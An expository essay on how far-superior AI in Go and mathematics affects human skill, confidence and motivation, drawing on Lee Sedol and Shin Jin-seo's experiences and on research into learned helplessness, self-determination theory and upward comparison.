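# Preserving human competence and motivation alongside vastly superior AI

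## What changes when machines are far better than people

Computer programs now outplay the best people at chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), and in 2026 AI systems began to prove mathematical conjectures that had been unsolved for decades. When a machine far outperforms people at something they care about, they may keep learning and trying, or they may give up. Professional Go has examples of both. Lee Sedol, a South Korean with 18 international titles, lost a match to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired in 2019. CNN (2019) reported his explanation that even a human number one would now stand below "an entity that cannot be defeated". Shin Jin-seo, also South Korean, studied with KataGo, a program of the same family as AlphaGo, and became world number one around 2020. Live in the Future's *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* quotes him crediting KataGo with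 "a massive role".

### Engines and superhuman AI

An engine is a program that plays a board game and rates moves. A player enters a position, and the engine returns a few candidate moves, each with a number, usually the chance of winning after that move. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround the most territory. The board allows roughly 10<sup>170</sup> positions, too many for any program to examine, so a strong one has to narrow its search. To build the Go engine AlphaGo, the company DeepMind trained a neural network on games between human experts and then on hundreds of thousands of games that the program played against itself. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's head, Hassabis (2026), says that the network picked out plausible moves, and a search then followed only the most promising lines and chose the move most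 likely to win.

KataGo, which the programmer David Wu created and anyone can download, also estimates the score. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told Lantz, who writes the newsletter Donkeyspace, that this made it more useful for study than any earlier engine, because people judge a Go position by counting points. *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (Griffin, 2026) reprints an MIT Technology Review feature in which the journalist Michelle Kim watched the professional Kim Chae-young study. KataGo marked its recommended move with a blue spot and showed winning chances beside the alternatives, but it gave no reasons. Kim Chae-young described the learning as building up a gut feeling more than reasoning through each move.

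A superhuman AI is one that reliably outperforms the best people at a given task. Reliability matters because a single win by either side proves little. Lee won one of his five games against AlphaGo, and CNN reported that he attributed that win to a bug. Ten years later, Shin told 김 (2026), in *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신*, that a game on even terms was still out of reach and that a human giving everything could barely hold on.

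Go players can measure the gap with a handicap, a starting advantage for the weaker player that makes the result uncertain. In a two-stone handicap, the weaker player places two stones before the opponent's first move, an advantage worth about 18 points. Morse told Lantz that FineArt, another strong program, gives professionals this handicap in casual online games and still wins around 90 percent of the time. In July 2026 Shin took two stones against KataGo in a formal match. He had five hours per game, and the engine had 20 seconds per move. He lost the first game and won the next two, by 4.5 and 11.5 points. Morse thought the last margin was "absurd", but suspected that the organisers had turned down some of the settings that make KataGo aggressive in handicap games. The measured gap therefore also depends on the clock and the settings.

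Superhuman Go programs still make mistakes. Hobbyists collect positions in which KataGo misreads very complicated fights, so that its developers can train it on them. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a post on the KataGo project, lists large-scale fights and unusual shapes among the weaknesses of modern Go programs. Morse went further and argued that Shin was the better calculator in the July match. He said Shin could work out where two lines of play led as well as KataGo could, but could not judge as accurately which outcome was better. This is one teacher's opinion about three games, but it suggests that a machine can be far better at a task overall while a person keeps up with it in some part of the work.

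### From Deep Blue to the proofs of 2026

The overtaking happened at different times in different fields:

- **1997.** IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.
- **March 2016.** AlphaGo beat Lee by four games to one, in front of an audience that Hassabis puts at more than 200 million. One of its moves was so odd that, as Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, recounts, DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000.
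- **2017.** A stronger version beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, by three games to none. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, beat the version that had faced Lee by 100 games to zero. DeepMind retired the program that year, and other programmers released open-source engines on the same model.
- **2026.** AI systems proved a run of old conjectures over the summer, and on September 8 OpenAI announced that its models had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar award, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) recounts.

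The period between 2016 and 2017 is useful for research on Go players because, for about a year, professionals knew that a machine could beat them but had no comparable engine at home. They could study AlphaGo's published games but could not use it to analyze their own. A change in their play or mood during that year is therefore more likely to come from the defeat than from an engine's help. From 2017 on, the two effects are hard to separate.

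### Skill, confidence and the will to try

Three things can change when a machine becomes better than humans at a task, and people tend to confuse the three in everyday talk. Competence is what a person can do without help. Perceived competence is how capable the person feels. Motivation is the will to do the task at all, and includes intrinsic motivation, which means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself.

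Suppose an amateur who has played at the same Go club for years runs her old games through an engine and finds thirty bad mistakes that neither she nor her opponents had noticed. She plays as well as she did the day before and likes the game as much, but she thinks less of her own play. If she instead spends a winter letting the engine choose her moves in friendly online games, her results look fine, so she stays confident and enthusiastic while her unaided play gets worse. If her favourite opponent moves away, she may stop practising altogether, although she is as strong as ever and knows it.

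Real cases are less clear-cut. Kim Chae-young used an engine to review the games of the top male players, who had seemed invincible to her, and found that they made mistakes too. "AI broke the psychological barrier," she told Michelle Kim. Her confidence rose because she lowered her estimate of these players, which required no improvement in her own play. But she was also studying with the engine, and in 2024 she won the Korean Go League's postseason playoffs as the only woman in the field, so her skill may well have improved too.

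The gap in skill that people perceive can also differ in size from the gap that ratings measure. In September 2026 Lee called the difference between himself and Shin one of "heaven and earth" (장, 2026, *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*). Live in the Future gives Shin's rating as 3,697 and Lee's in 2016 as roughly 3,540. On the Elo scale, a player who leads by *d* points has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>). A lead of 157 points gives about 0.71, or seven wins in ten games, which is a clear advantage but a smaller one than Lee's phrase suggests. This doesn't prove Lee wrong, because he may have meant his play after seven years of retirement, and ratings a decade apart compare each man with different rivals. But it does show why researchers studying skill should measure it rather than rely only on asking people how good they are.

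Each of the three needs its own measurement. Tests taken without help measure competence, and questionnaires measure perceived competence. Voluntary behavior is a better guide to motivation, in particular whether people return to the activity and whether they show persistence, which means continuing with a hard task instead of skipping or quitting it. A high score on work done with an AI assistant doesn't measure any of the three.

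### Three reasons to stop trying

People may stop trying because they believe they cannot succeed. Psychologists use the term learned helplessness for the passivity that follows outcomes a person cannot control, such as losing every game to an engine whatever one tries. The obvious remedy is to change the odds by handicapping the engine, finding an opponent of similar strength, or choosing a problem small enough that effort visibly changes the result.

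Substitution occurs when someone may be quite sure of succeeding but still doesn't try, because using the machine's answer takes less effort. A student who could solve an equation in ten minutes takes the answer she can get in five seconds. Encouragement does little for her, since she never doubted herself. Making the answer harder to get would change her behaviour, whether through a delay before help arrives, a limit on how much she can have, or a rule against it. Competitive Go relies on a rule, and players evidently believe the temptation to break it is real. Ryu's *Did the Chinese Player Who Defeated Shin Jinseo Use 'AI Tricks'?* reports that in 2022 the Chinese professional Yang Dingxin accused a colleague, Li Xianhao, of using AI help, without offering clear evidence, and challenged him to play in a room with all signals blocked and no bathroom breaks.

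People can also stop seeing the point of an activity. They could succeed and don't mind the effort, but success no longer seems to matter. Lee told Michelle Kim that he had learned Go as an art, and that copying moves "from an answer key" is not art. He said he used to inspire fans by advancing the game's techniques, and that his reason for playing had gone. An easier opponent would not restore that reason, and neither would a ban on engines during play, because everyone would still know that a program could find a better move. If anything helps, it is a different account of what the activity is for. Shin, for example, told Kim that his games can tell a kind of story no machine could tell.

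The wrong remedy can do harm. A teacher who takes the assistant away from a student who already feels helpless leaves him alone with a task he expects to fail. Giving easy exercises to a student who sees no point in the subject gives her more work she finds pointless. Removing the assistant for an afternoon is a rough test of which reason applies. The student who was only saving effort gets on with the task. The student who feels helpless does not, unless the task is also made easier. The student who sees no point in the subject can do the work if somebody asks, but stops when nobody does.

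The reasons also combine and reinforce each other. A person who lets a machine do the work for long enough may lose the skill through disuse, which is called deskilling, and the belief that he cannot manage alone then becomes true. Lee's 2019 explanation combined two reasons, that the top was out of reach and that being the best human no longer counted as the top. Resignation, meaning giving up effort or ambition because it no longer achieves or means anything, covers both. Substitution requires no such belief, and a person can happily and gradually come to rely on the machine.

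### Rival, helper and replacement

The same program can be a person's rival or helper. AlphaGo was Lee's rival, while KataGo is mostly a helper. 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) contrasts the aims of two matches. In 2016 the organisers wanted to know whether a machine could beat a human, while in 2026 they wanted to know how far a human pupil could get against a machine teacher that gave him a two-stone handicap. At a demonstration that Digital Today covered, Lee said he now finds the teaching more surprising than the playing.

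AI can help people improve at a task or do the task for them. An engine that reviews a finished game can make the player more competent in an obvious way, because she still has to choose her own moves next time. An assistant that writes a student's essay makes those choices for her, so it has no obvious way to improve her writing and makes it easy to substitute its work for her own.

Replacement goes further, because the machine does the whole task and nobody needs a person to do it. This has not happened to professional Go players, because what a tournament offers is people playing. Park Jeong-sang, a South Korean commentator, told Michelle Kim that games between AI programs are too complex for fans to follow and too flawless to thrill them. In mathematics, by contrast, a machine's proof can supply the theorem that was needed. Quanta Magazine quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson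 as expecting that nobody will need him to prove a theorem again. Go is therefore good evidence about rivals and helpers but much weaker evidence about replacement, since Go players who stay motivated still have an audience and a job, and many other workers could lose their jobs.

### Kinds of evidence

Psychologists began studying control, failure and comparison long before machines could play Go. Their experiments can show cause and effect, since the researcher decides who gets the unsolvable puzzle or the brilliant competitor, but the tasks are short and participants seldom care much about them. Experiments that give people an AI assistant and later take it away are more relevant, and they can separate what people learned from what the assistant did for them. But most last only minutes or weeks, so they don't show the effects over a career of several decades.

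Game records cover those decades, and the players care a great deal, but engines reached everyone at about the same time, which leaves no unexposed group for comparison. Agreement with an engine is also an awkward measure of skill. A 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League (baduk is the Korean name for Go) found that Shin's moves matched AI recommendations 37.5 percent of the time, against an average of 28.5 percent for all players. Some of that agreement may be memory, since players say that the first 50 moves of a game are often identical to what an engine suggests. A 2023 paper by Shin and colleagues (the lead author is not the player) concluded that professionals make better decisions than before the engines came. TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive player, disputes this in the essay *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, arguing that the paper's own data show a minimal effect.

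Researchers can't tell from records of moves why a person played, so they need interviews, surveys and counts of who takes up an activity and who leaves it. Interviews favour famous people and those who stayed, and the reasons people give can change over time. In 2019 Lee spoke of an opponent nobody could beat. By 2024, according to Asia Economy's *Lee Sedol*, he was saying he had retired because he could no longer enjoy the game. Both may be true, but a researcher with only one of the interviews would classify him differently depending on which one it was.

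Trials of different designs of AI assistance provide the most direct evidence about remedies, because they can compare full answers with hints, delays or limits for the same kind of learner. Evidence can settle less about whether a person's effort still has a point, because that is partly a question of value. A survey can show how many mathematicians feel that their work has lost its purpose, but deciding whether they are right requires argument.

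## How competence and control affect the will to try

Two lines of psychological research suggest that people try when they expect their own actions to make a difference. Some psychologists asked why people take up hard tasks that nobody makes them do, and others began by studying animals that had given up.

### Competence, autonomy and relatedness

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, one of the most widely applied theories of motivation. In *Self-Determination Theory and the Facilitation of Intrinsic Motivation, Social Development, and Well-Being*, they proposed that people have three innate psychological needs. Competence here means the need to feel effective, which has more to do with how capable people think they are than with their measured skill. Autonomy is the need to act by one's own choice, and relatedness is the need to feel close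 to other people. Ryan and Deci expect people to become passive when social conditions frustrate these needs.

Self-determination theory covers more than intrinsic motivation. Howard, Bureau and colleagues (2021), in *Student Motivation and Associated Outcomes*, distinguish motives that come from external incentives, ego involvement, personal value and intrinsic interest. A student who finds statistics dull may still work hard at it because she wants to be an epidemiologist, and self-determination theorists would count her effort as largely her own choice. They use the term amotivation for having no reason to work at all.

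Deci and Ryan expect people to be most motivated by tasks near the limit of their ability. A chess player learns little about her ability from beating a beginner or losing to a program that beats everybody. The psychologist John Atkinson put a similar idea into a formula in 1957. He assumed that people value a success more when it is less likely, so that a success with probability *p* has the value 1 − *p*. The motivation to attempt a task is then proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at even odds. At a 5 or 95 percent chance of success, it is less than a fifth of the maximum. This is a simplification (Atkinson expected people who fear failure to avoid even odds), but it shows why a handicap like the one Shin took against KataGo can make a hopeless game worth playing.

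There is a lot of evidence for the theory, though its proponents gathered much of it. *We Know This Much is (Meta-Analytically) True* (Ryan, Duineveld and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 60 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and concluded that they largely support the theory. The best experimental evidence concerns feedback and rewards. In 1999 Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan pooled 128 experiments, many of which measured intrinsic motivation by whether people continued a task when they were free to stop. Positive feedback raised this measure by 0.33 standard deviations, and rewards for completing the task lowered it by 0.36. Judy Cameron and David Pierce, who had run their own meta-analysis, disputed that rewards generally reduce intrinsic motivation but also found that praise increases it.

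Other findings are correlations. Among students, a sense of competence predicts self-determined motivation most strongly, followed by autonomy and then relatedness. In one meta-analysis in the review by Ryan and colleagues, people who dropped out of sport differed from those who stayed by 0.8 standard deviations in amotivation (having no reason to take part), but by only 0.27 in self-determined motivation (wanting to take part). However, the analysis had only five sets of data, and the spread between them was larger than the average gap in amotivation, so the figure could be quite different in another sport.

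Deci and Ryan also claim that the three needs are universal, which Howard and Slemp (2026) consider hard to test without very large collections of studies. A teacher who bans AI assistants gives students practice but, if the claim about autonomy is right, may also make them feel that the work is no longer theirs. Howard, Slemp and Wang (2024) note that controlling ways of teaching are still relatively common, despite growing evidence for more supportive ones.

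### Self-efficacy

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term self-efficacy for a person's belief that she can do what a particular task requires. It is narrower than self-esteem, since someone may think well of herself and still be sure she cannot learn to swim. *Learned Helplessness in Humans* (Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale, 1978) quotes a distinction Bandura drew in 1977. People may give up because they doubt they can perform the task, or because they know they can perform it but expect nothing to come of it. Those who doubt their ability need skill and confidence, while those who expect nothing need their surroundings to change so that the skills they already have get results again. A training course will not do much for a programmer who is sure of her ability but expects no employer to pay for it.

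Bandura thought that people build self-efficacy mainly from mastery experiences, meaning successes they achieve through their own effort. Seeing similar people succeed and hearing encouragement also help, but less. Abramson and colleagues describe an experiment by Teasdale that fits this view. People who had failed at a task either succeeded at another one or recalled similar past successes. Both experiences made them less inclined to blame themselves for the failure, but only the real success improved their later performance. This suggests that a correct answer from an AI assistant does little for a person's self-efficacy if they credit the assistant with it.

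### The helplessness experiments

In the 1960s, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania noticed that dogs given electric shocks in a harness later failed to escape shocks elsewhere, even though they only had to jump over a barrier. In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) tested whether the shocks themselves or the dogs' lack of control over them caused this failure.

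The experiment compared three groups of eight dogs. The first group received 64 shocks in a harness and could end each one by pressing a panel with the head. The second group was yoked to the first, so each shock lasted as long as the first group's average on that trial, and pressing the panel had no effect. The third group received no shocks in the harness. A day later, each dog had ten trials in a box with two compartments. In each trial the lights went out, and ten seconds later a shock began, which the dog could end by jumping into the other compartment.

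Six of the eight yoked dogs failed to escape on at least nine of the ten trials. Only one of the dogs without earlier shocks did so badly, and none of the dogs that had controlled the shocks did. The yoked dogs had received the same amount of shock as those with control, so the difference had to come from control. When Seligman and Maier retested the six helpless dogs a week later, five still failed on every trial.

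They defined control by comparing two probabilities. An outcome is uncontrollable for an animal if, for every action open to it,

P(outcome | action) = P(outcome | no action).

Seligman and Maier argued that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did stopped the shock, expected the same in the new box, and so had little reason to start moving. Some of these dogs jumped the barrier once or twice and then went back to sitting through the shock, which suggests the earlier experience had also made it harder for them to learn that jumping worked.

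In a second experiment, nine dogs learned to escape shocks in the box before receiving shocks in the harness that they couldn't stop. In the harness, they kept pressing the useless panels more than inexperienced dogs did. Back in the box, they escaped about as well as dogs that had received no harness shocks. Another nine dogs, which had no control over their first shocks in the box, did not get this protection. In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog* (1968), Seligman, Maier and Geer later relieved the helplessness by repeatedly forcing dogs to make the movement that ended the shock.

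*Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man* (Hiroto and Seligman, 1975) adapted the design for 96 students. In the first stage, some students tried to stop a loud tone by pressing a button. Others looked at patterns and tried to work out which feature, such as a square border, the experimenter had chosen as correct. For the students who were meant to become helpless, the button did nothing, or the experimenter called out "correct" and "incorrect" in an order fixed in advance. In the second stage, everyone had a solvable task, either stopping a tone by sliding a knob or solving 20 anagrams all scrambled in the same pattern.

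Students who had lacked control did worse in three of the four combinations of first and second task. The effect also carried over between different kinds of task, as students who had failed to stop the tone were worse at anagrams. In the fourth combination, insoluble patterns followed by anagrams, Hiroto and Seligman found no significant effect until they reran it with four insoluble problems instead of three. Each group had eight students and one result needed a second attempt, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment's fame suggests. Hiroto and Seligman also acknowledged that students saw both tasks as part of the same experiment, so it was unclear whether the effect continued outside the laboratory.

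One comparison group heard the same tones as the helpless students but was told only to sit and listen. These students did not become helpless. Exposure to something uncontrollable apparently did harm only when a person had tried to control it and failed, so watching a program defeat a champion should do less damage than losing to it repeatedly. Students in the helpless groups performed worse than the others, but on questionnaires they did not report trying any less. The experiment is therefore better evidence about learning and performance than about the will to try.

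### How people explain failure

The original theory of learned helplessness did not distinguish a student who thinks a problem has no solution from one who thinks everyone else can solve it. Abramson and colleagues called the first case universal helplessness and the second personal helplessness. A father who can do nothing about his child's incurable leukemia is universally helpless, because no one else could do anything either. A student who studies endlessly, hires tutors and still fails exams that his classmates pass is personally helpless. Both may stop trying, but the revised theory predicts that only the student will think less of himself.

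Whether failure hurts a person's self-esteem depends on how she compares with what Abramson and colleagues call "relevant others". A schoolchild's self-esteem does not suffer when she fails at problems that only professional mathematicians can solve, though it may if her classmates can solve them. On this account, losing to an engine should hurt a player's self-esteem only if she thinks she ought to measure herself against it. By the same reasoning, a Go teacher who reassures a pupil that nobody can beat KataGo may protect her self-esteem, but gives her no reason to keep trying to beat it.

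People also differ in how long they expect the cause of a failure to last and how much of their lives they expect it to affect. A student who does badly on a mathematics test and thinks "I'm stupid" expects the cause to last and to harm their work in other subjects, while one who thinks "I had a cold, and colds ruin my arithmetic" expects it to pass and to affect little else. Abramson and colleagues predicted that helplessness would last as long and spread as widely as the person expects the cause to.

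In an experiment by Roth and Kubal, students failed at a task and then took part in what they thought was an unrelated study. Those who had been told that the first task was a good predictor of college grades did worse in the second study than those who had been told it was just an experiment in learning. Tennen and Eller gave students insoluble problems, labeled so that they seemed to get either easier or harder. Failing at problems that seemed to get easier impaired later work on anagrams, while failing at problems that seemed to get harder improved it.

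But the results varied. In *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure* (1976), Klein, Fencil-Morse and Seligman found that depressed students performed much better when they blamed the difficulty of the problems instead of their own incompetence. According to Abramson and colleagues, the performance of students who were not depressed suffered whichever explanation they adopted. Two other experiments found no later impairment, even in the standard helpless group. Abramson and colleagues admitted that they were mostly explaining results after the fact, since few researchers had recorded how people accounted for their failures.

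### The reversal of 2016

In 2016, almost 50 years after the dog experiments, Maier and Seligman concluded that passivity is the default response to prolonged adversity, and that an animal overcomes it by learning that it has control. They had assumed the reverse, that an animal is ready to act until it learns that it has no control. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) sets out the evidence for the newer view, most of it from male rats. Prolonged shock activates serotonin-releasing cells in the brainstem, and this produces passivity and fear without any learning about control. If a rat discovers that it can stop the shock, part of its prefrontal cortex becomes active and inhibits those cells.

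The strongest evidence comes from experiments that separated having control from the brain activity that normally goes with it. Researchers inactivated the prefrontal region in rats that could end shocks by turning a wheel. The rats turned the wheel as well as before, but later behaved as if they had never had control. When researchers activated the region in rats that could not stop the shocks, those rats later escaped normally when escape was possible.

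The new account also explains why passivity after uncontrollable shock usually fades within two or three days, which would be odd if the animal had learned that it is powerless in general. The dogs that still failed after a week had received more shocks in the box in the meantime, so they are not clear evidence against this pattern. The protection that comes from control lasts much longer. Rats that could control shocks in adolescence, at 35 days old, were still protected 56 days later. Control over shocks even protected rats from the effects of being defeated by another animal a week later in a different room.

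The reversal means that prevention requires more than avoiding uncontrollable failure. A learner also needs to overcome difficulties through her own actions, preferably before she meets something she cannot control. Easy successes may not protect her, because activating the prefrontal region protected the rats only when it happened during a stressor. The rats also had to learn the connection between their actions and the results, since turning the wheel out of habit gave no protection. Baratta and colleagues suggest by analogy that a child with a bad grade should work out whether effort, talent or an unfair test was to blame, instead of learning a fixed routine.

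This extrapolates a long way from experiments that gave rats electric shocks, and Baratta and colleagues call their translation to people speculative. In their experiments, control did not protect female rats, although they learned to turn the wheel as well as males did. The females seemed to learn it as a habit, and they gained protection when the researchers blocked certain dopamine receptors in the prefrontal cortex. It is unknown whether women and men differ in a similar way. The general advice to give people real control over hard tasks does not depend only on the rat experiments, because it also agrees with Bandura's view of mastery and with Teasdale's experiment.

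### What a stronger machine puts out of reach

Helplessness in the strict sense requires outcomes that don't depend on a person's actions, and some outcomes still depend on them when a machine is better. A Go player who studies seriously for a year will probably improve and win more games at her club, whether or not KataGo exists. She has as much control over her progress and her games against people as she had before KataGo.

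She has no control over whether she becomes the best player, human or machine, because her chance is about zero whether or not she trains. Lee's remark about an entity that cannot be defeated concerned this outcome. Income and discovery are partly within a person's control. A translator can still improve her translations, but better work may no longer raise her fees if clients are content with a machine's. A mathematician can still work towards a proof, but she cannot prevent an AI system from finding it first. If a year's work used to raise someone's chance of a discovery from 1 percent to 20, and now raises it only to 3, she still has some control, but much less reason to spend the year.

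How far discouragement spreads should depend on what people conclude from losing to machines. A player who concludes only that programs are better at Go can put her effort into something else. Someone who concludes that machines will soon be better at everything, and stay better, may keep her self-esteem, since the fault is not hers, but still see little reason to start anything.

Therapists often help discouraged people find a less sweeping explanation for their failures, but Abramson and colleagues recommended this only when the original explanation is unrealistic. When a goal really is out of reach, they proposed giving it up or caring less about it, and finding other goals the person can attain. Their example was a student who fails to come top of the class but can still become a competent teacher and lead a satisfying life. So someone who wanted to be the best player in the world, human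 or AI, needs a new ambition more than encouragement.

Success that people can't control can also reduce motivation. Abramson and colleagues describe a person who receives $1,000 a month from a trust fund whatever she does. She isn't sad about it, but she may become passive, and may be slow to learn if the money later comes to depend on her actions. They cite several experiments in which rewards unrelated to behavior had these effects, and one with contrary results. An AI assistant resembles the trust fund only in part, because the user has to ask and so controls whether she gets an answer. But the quality of the answer may depend very little on how well she could have reasoned herself.

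### The choice between trying and asking

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate how substitution can tempt even a confident person.

A student has a problem whose solution is worth *V* = 10 to her. If she works alone, her chance of solving it is *p* = 0.7. She gets enjoyment worth *u* = 3 from the work and spends effort worth *c* = 4. If she asks an AI, which in this example is always right, she pays only a small cost of *a* = 0.5 for the trouble of asking. The two options are worth

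trying alone: *pV* + *u* − *c* = 7 + 3 − 4 = 6

asking the AI: *V* − *a* = 10 − 0.5 = 9.5

so she asks. Before she had the assistant, her alternative was to leave the problem alone, which was worth 0, and trying was worthwhile if her chance of success was above 10 percent. With the assistant, even certain success would not be enough, because trying would then be worth 9. Building up her confidence therefore cannot change her choice.

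Trying becomes as attractive as asking when *pV* + *u* − *c* = *V* − *a*. Solving for enjoyment gives

*u* = (1 − *p*)*V* + *c* − *a* = 3 + 4 − 0.5 = 6.5,

so she would have to enjoy the work more than twice as much. Solving instead for the cost of asking gives

*a* = (1 − *p*)*V* + *c* − *u* = 3 + 4 − 3 = 4,

or eight times the present cost. Delays and limits act on this cost.

So far the student cares only about today's problem. Suppose working alone also teaches her something that asking would not, and this will be worth *L* = 5 to her later. If she gives a future benefit the weight *δ*, where 1 means it counts as much as a present one, then trying is worth 6 + 5*δ*. She should try if *δ* is above 0.7.

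| Version of the example | Trying alone | Asking the AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original values | 6 | 9.5 |
| Certain success, *p* = 1 | 9 | 9.5 |
| More enjoyment, *u* = 6.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Higher cost of asking, *a* = 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Later learning counted in full, *δ* = 1 | 11 | 9.5 |
| Later learning counted at half, *δ* = 0.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 |

The value of learning, *L*, depends on what a student expects from the future. If she thinks AI will make the skill worthless, *L* is zero for her, and she will not try, however patient she is. Substitution then has the same cause as resignation, although to an observer she looks like any student saving time.

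Impatience can also make her go back on her own plans. Suppose she counts anything that isn't immediate at half its value. On Sunday she thinks about Monday's problem and halves all the costs and benefits, because they all lie ahead. Trying is worth 5.5 and asking 4.75, so she plans to work alone. On Monday only the learning is still in the future, so she halves only that. Trying is now worth 8.5 and asking 9.5, so she asks the AI. If she could lock the assistant on Sunday night, she would do better by her Sunday judgment.

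## What comparison with a far better performer does to people

The student choosing between a hard problem and an AI's answer considered only what she herself stood to gain or lose. People also look at how well others are doing, and this can change how capable they feel and how hard they try. Psychologists call it upward comparison when people judge themselves against someone who performs better.

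### Whom people compare themselves with

Festinger (1954), in *A Theory of Social Comparison Processes*, proposed that people want to know how good they are and, when they have no objective measure, compare themselves with others. He thought they prefer others near their own level because, according to the encyclopedia article *Social Comparison Processes*, comparison with someone very different produces an imprecise and unstable judgment. People are less inclined to compare themselves with someone as the gap in ability widens. Festinger's example was a chess beginner, who does not compare himself with the recognized masters.

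He also thought that people constantly want to improve their abilities. Noba's *Social Comparison*, a textbook chapter, quotes him as calling this "a unidirectional drive upward". Someone slightly better is therefore a useful target. By the same theory, a program that beats every human should trouble hardly anyone, because hardly anyone would compare themselves with it.

But people can't always choose whom they compare themselves with. A tournament player has to face the opponent she is assigned, and an editor sees her colleague's work whether she wants to or not. Reich and Teeny (2025) point out in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?* that more recent research has examined comparisons that the situation forces on people.

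Abraham Tesser's 1988 self-evaluation maintenance model explains why the same success can please one person and hurt another. The reaction depends on how close someone is to the person who succeeded and how much the activity matters to their own self-image. A violinist whose sister wins a mathematics prize can take some pride in it. If the sister wins the violin competition they both entered, it hurts, probably more than a stranger's victory would. Tesser expected people who are hurt in this way to protect their self-esteem by putting in less effort or by deciding that the activity matters less to them. They may also protect it by hindering the other person. When Tesser and Jonathan Smith had people give clues in a word game, those who thought the game measured an important ability gave their friends harder clues than they gave strangers.

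In 1997 Penelope Lockwood and Ziva Kunda found that a star changed people's views of themselves only if the star excelled in their own field, and that the direction of the change depended on whether the success seemed attainable. In one experiment, accounting students read about an outstanding fourth-year student. First-year students, who still had time to match her, came away with a higher opinion of themselves, but fourth-year students, who had run out of time, did not. Students who thought intelligence could grow were also more likely to be inspired than those who thought it was fixed.

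### Students who graded excellent essays

Lockwood and Kunda measured perceived competence, or how people rated themselves. Rogers and Feller (2016) measured behavior in *Discouraged by Peer Excellence*. They studied an online course that required students to grade one another's essays, and followed the 5,740 who wrote the essay and graded at least three others. The course distributed the essays at random, so some students got an exceptionally good batch. Students needed a final grade of 85 to earn a certificate, and there was no grading on a curve, so other students' excellence didn't reduce anyone's chances.

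About 68 percent of the students who graded average essays earned the certificate, compared with 45 percent of the 100 students who graded the best ones. With so few students, the second figure could easily be off by ten points in either direction. Grading the very best essays apparently did a lot of harm, but hardly anyone else was affected. Among the fifth of students with the best batches, 64 percent earned the certificate, or about 66 percent without those 100. Grading poor essays didn't help anyone.

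Rogers and Feller ran an online experiment with 361 people. Everyone wrote a short essay, graded either two excellent essays or two poor ones, and could then write a second essay for a possible bonus. Of those who read excellent essays, 27 percent wrote again, compared with 43 percent of those who read poor ones. The excellent-essay readers also felt less able to match what they had read and were less likely to see such writing as an important part of who they were. In the statistical analysis, their lower perceived ability helped explain why fewer of them wrote again, but their weaker identification with writing did not. Since no group read average essays, some of the difference may be due to the poor essays encouraging people.

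Rogers and Feller think that the students mistook excellent essays for typical ones, and so underestimated how they compared with the rest of the class. They suggest telling graders when a piece of work is exceptional. People are unlikely to make this mistake when they know they are looking at a machine's work, because nobody thinks a Go program like KataGo is a typical player. But they can easily make it when others pass off AI output as their own. A student who grades three polished essays without knowing that a chatbot wrote them has the same reason to be discouraged as those 100 students.

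### Superstars in golf and chess

In a competition, a star also takes the prize, which may reduce effort even among rivals whose confidence is intact. Bilen and Matros (2023), in *The Queen's Gambit*, describe this with a model of two players. An ordinary player puts in effort *e*<sub>1</sub> and a superstar puts in *e*<sub>2</sub>. The superstar is *θ* times as able, and the ordinary player wins with probability

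*e*<sub>1</sub> / (*e*<sub>1</sub> + *θe*<sub>2</sub>).

The model also assumes that pressure makes each unit of effort *θ* times as costly for the ordinary player. If the prize is worth 1 to both, and each responds as well as possible to the other, then

ordinary player's effort = *θ* / (1 + *θ*²)²

ordinary player's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + *θ*²).

Against an equal, the ordinary player's effort is 0.25 and the chance of winning is 50 percent. Against someone twice as able, effort falls to 0.08 and the chance to 20 percent. Against someone three times as able, they fall to 0.03 and 10 percent. A big enough reward for an upset can change this pattern. If winning is worth 10 to the ordinary player and 1 to the superstar, the ordinary player's effort rises until the superstar is about 1.8 times as able, and then falls.

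The best-known evidence comes from golf. In *Quitters Never Win*, Brown (2011) found that professionals scored about 0.2 strokes worse in the first round, and 0.8 strokes worse over the tournament, when Tiger Woods was playing. According to Kellogg Insight's *Golf Lessons*, she believed they were "scaling back their effort" in events they expected Woods to win. The effect disappeared when Woods was in a slump, which fits her explanation.

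Connolly and Rendleman (2014), in *The (Adverse) Incentive Effects of Competing with Superstars*, replied that Brown's design was faulty and that a corrected version gives no evidence of an effect. They objected that her sample lacked some tournaments, and they disagreed with how she treated scores from the same tournament. All the golfers in an event face the same weather and hole positions, so a hundred bad scores on a windy day are closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred.

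In *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017) reran the analysis with both corrections. Highly ranked golfers still scored 0.68 strokes worse in the first round when Woods played, but the result was only borderline significant. Over the whole tournament, they scored 1.1 strokes worse, with a standard error of 1.1, so the data are compatible with anything from an improvement of about one stroke to a loss of more than three. Babington and colleagues also found no reliable effect on the leading rivals of Annika Sörenstam in women's golf, or of Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn in skiing. Brown's evidence is weaker than it first looked, although the golf data are too noisy to rule out an effect of the size she reported.

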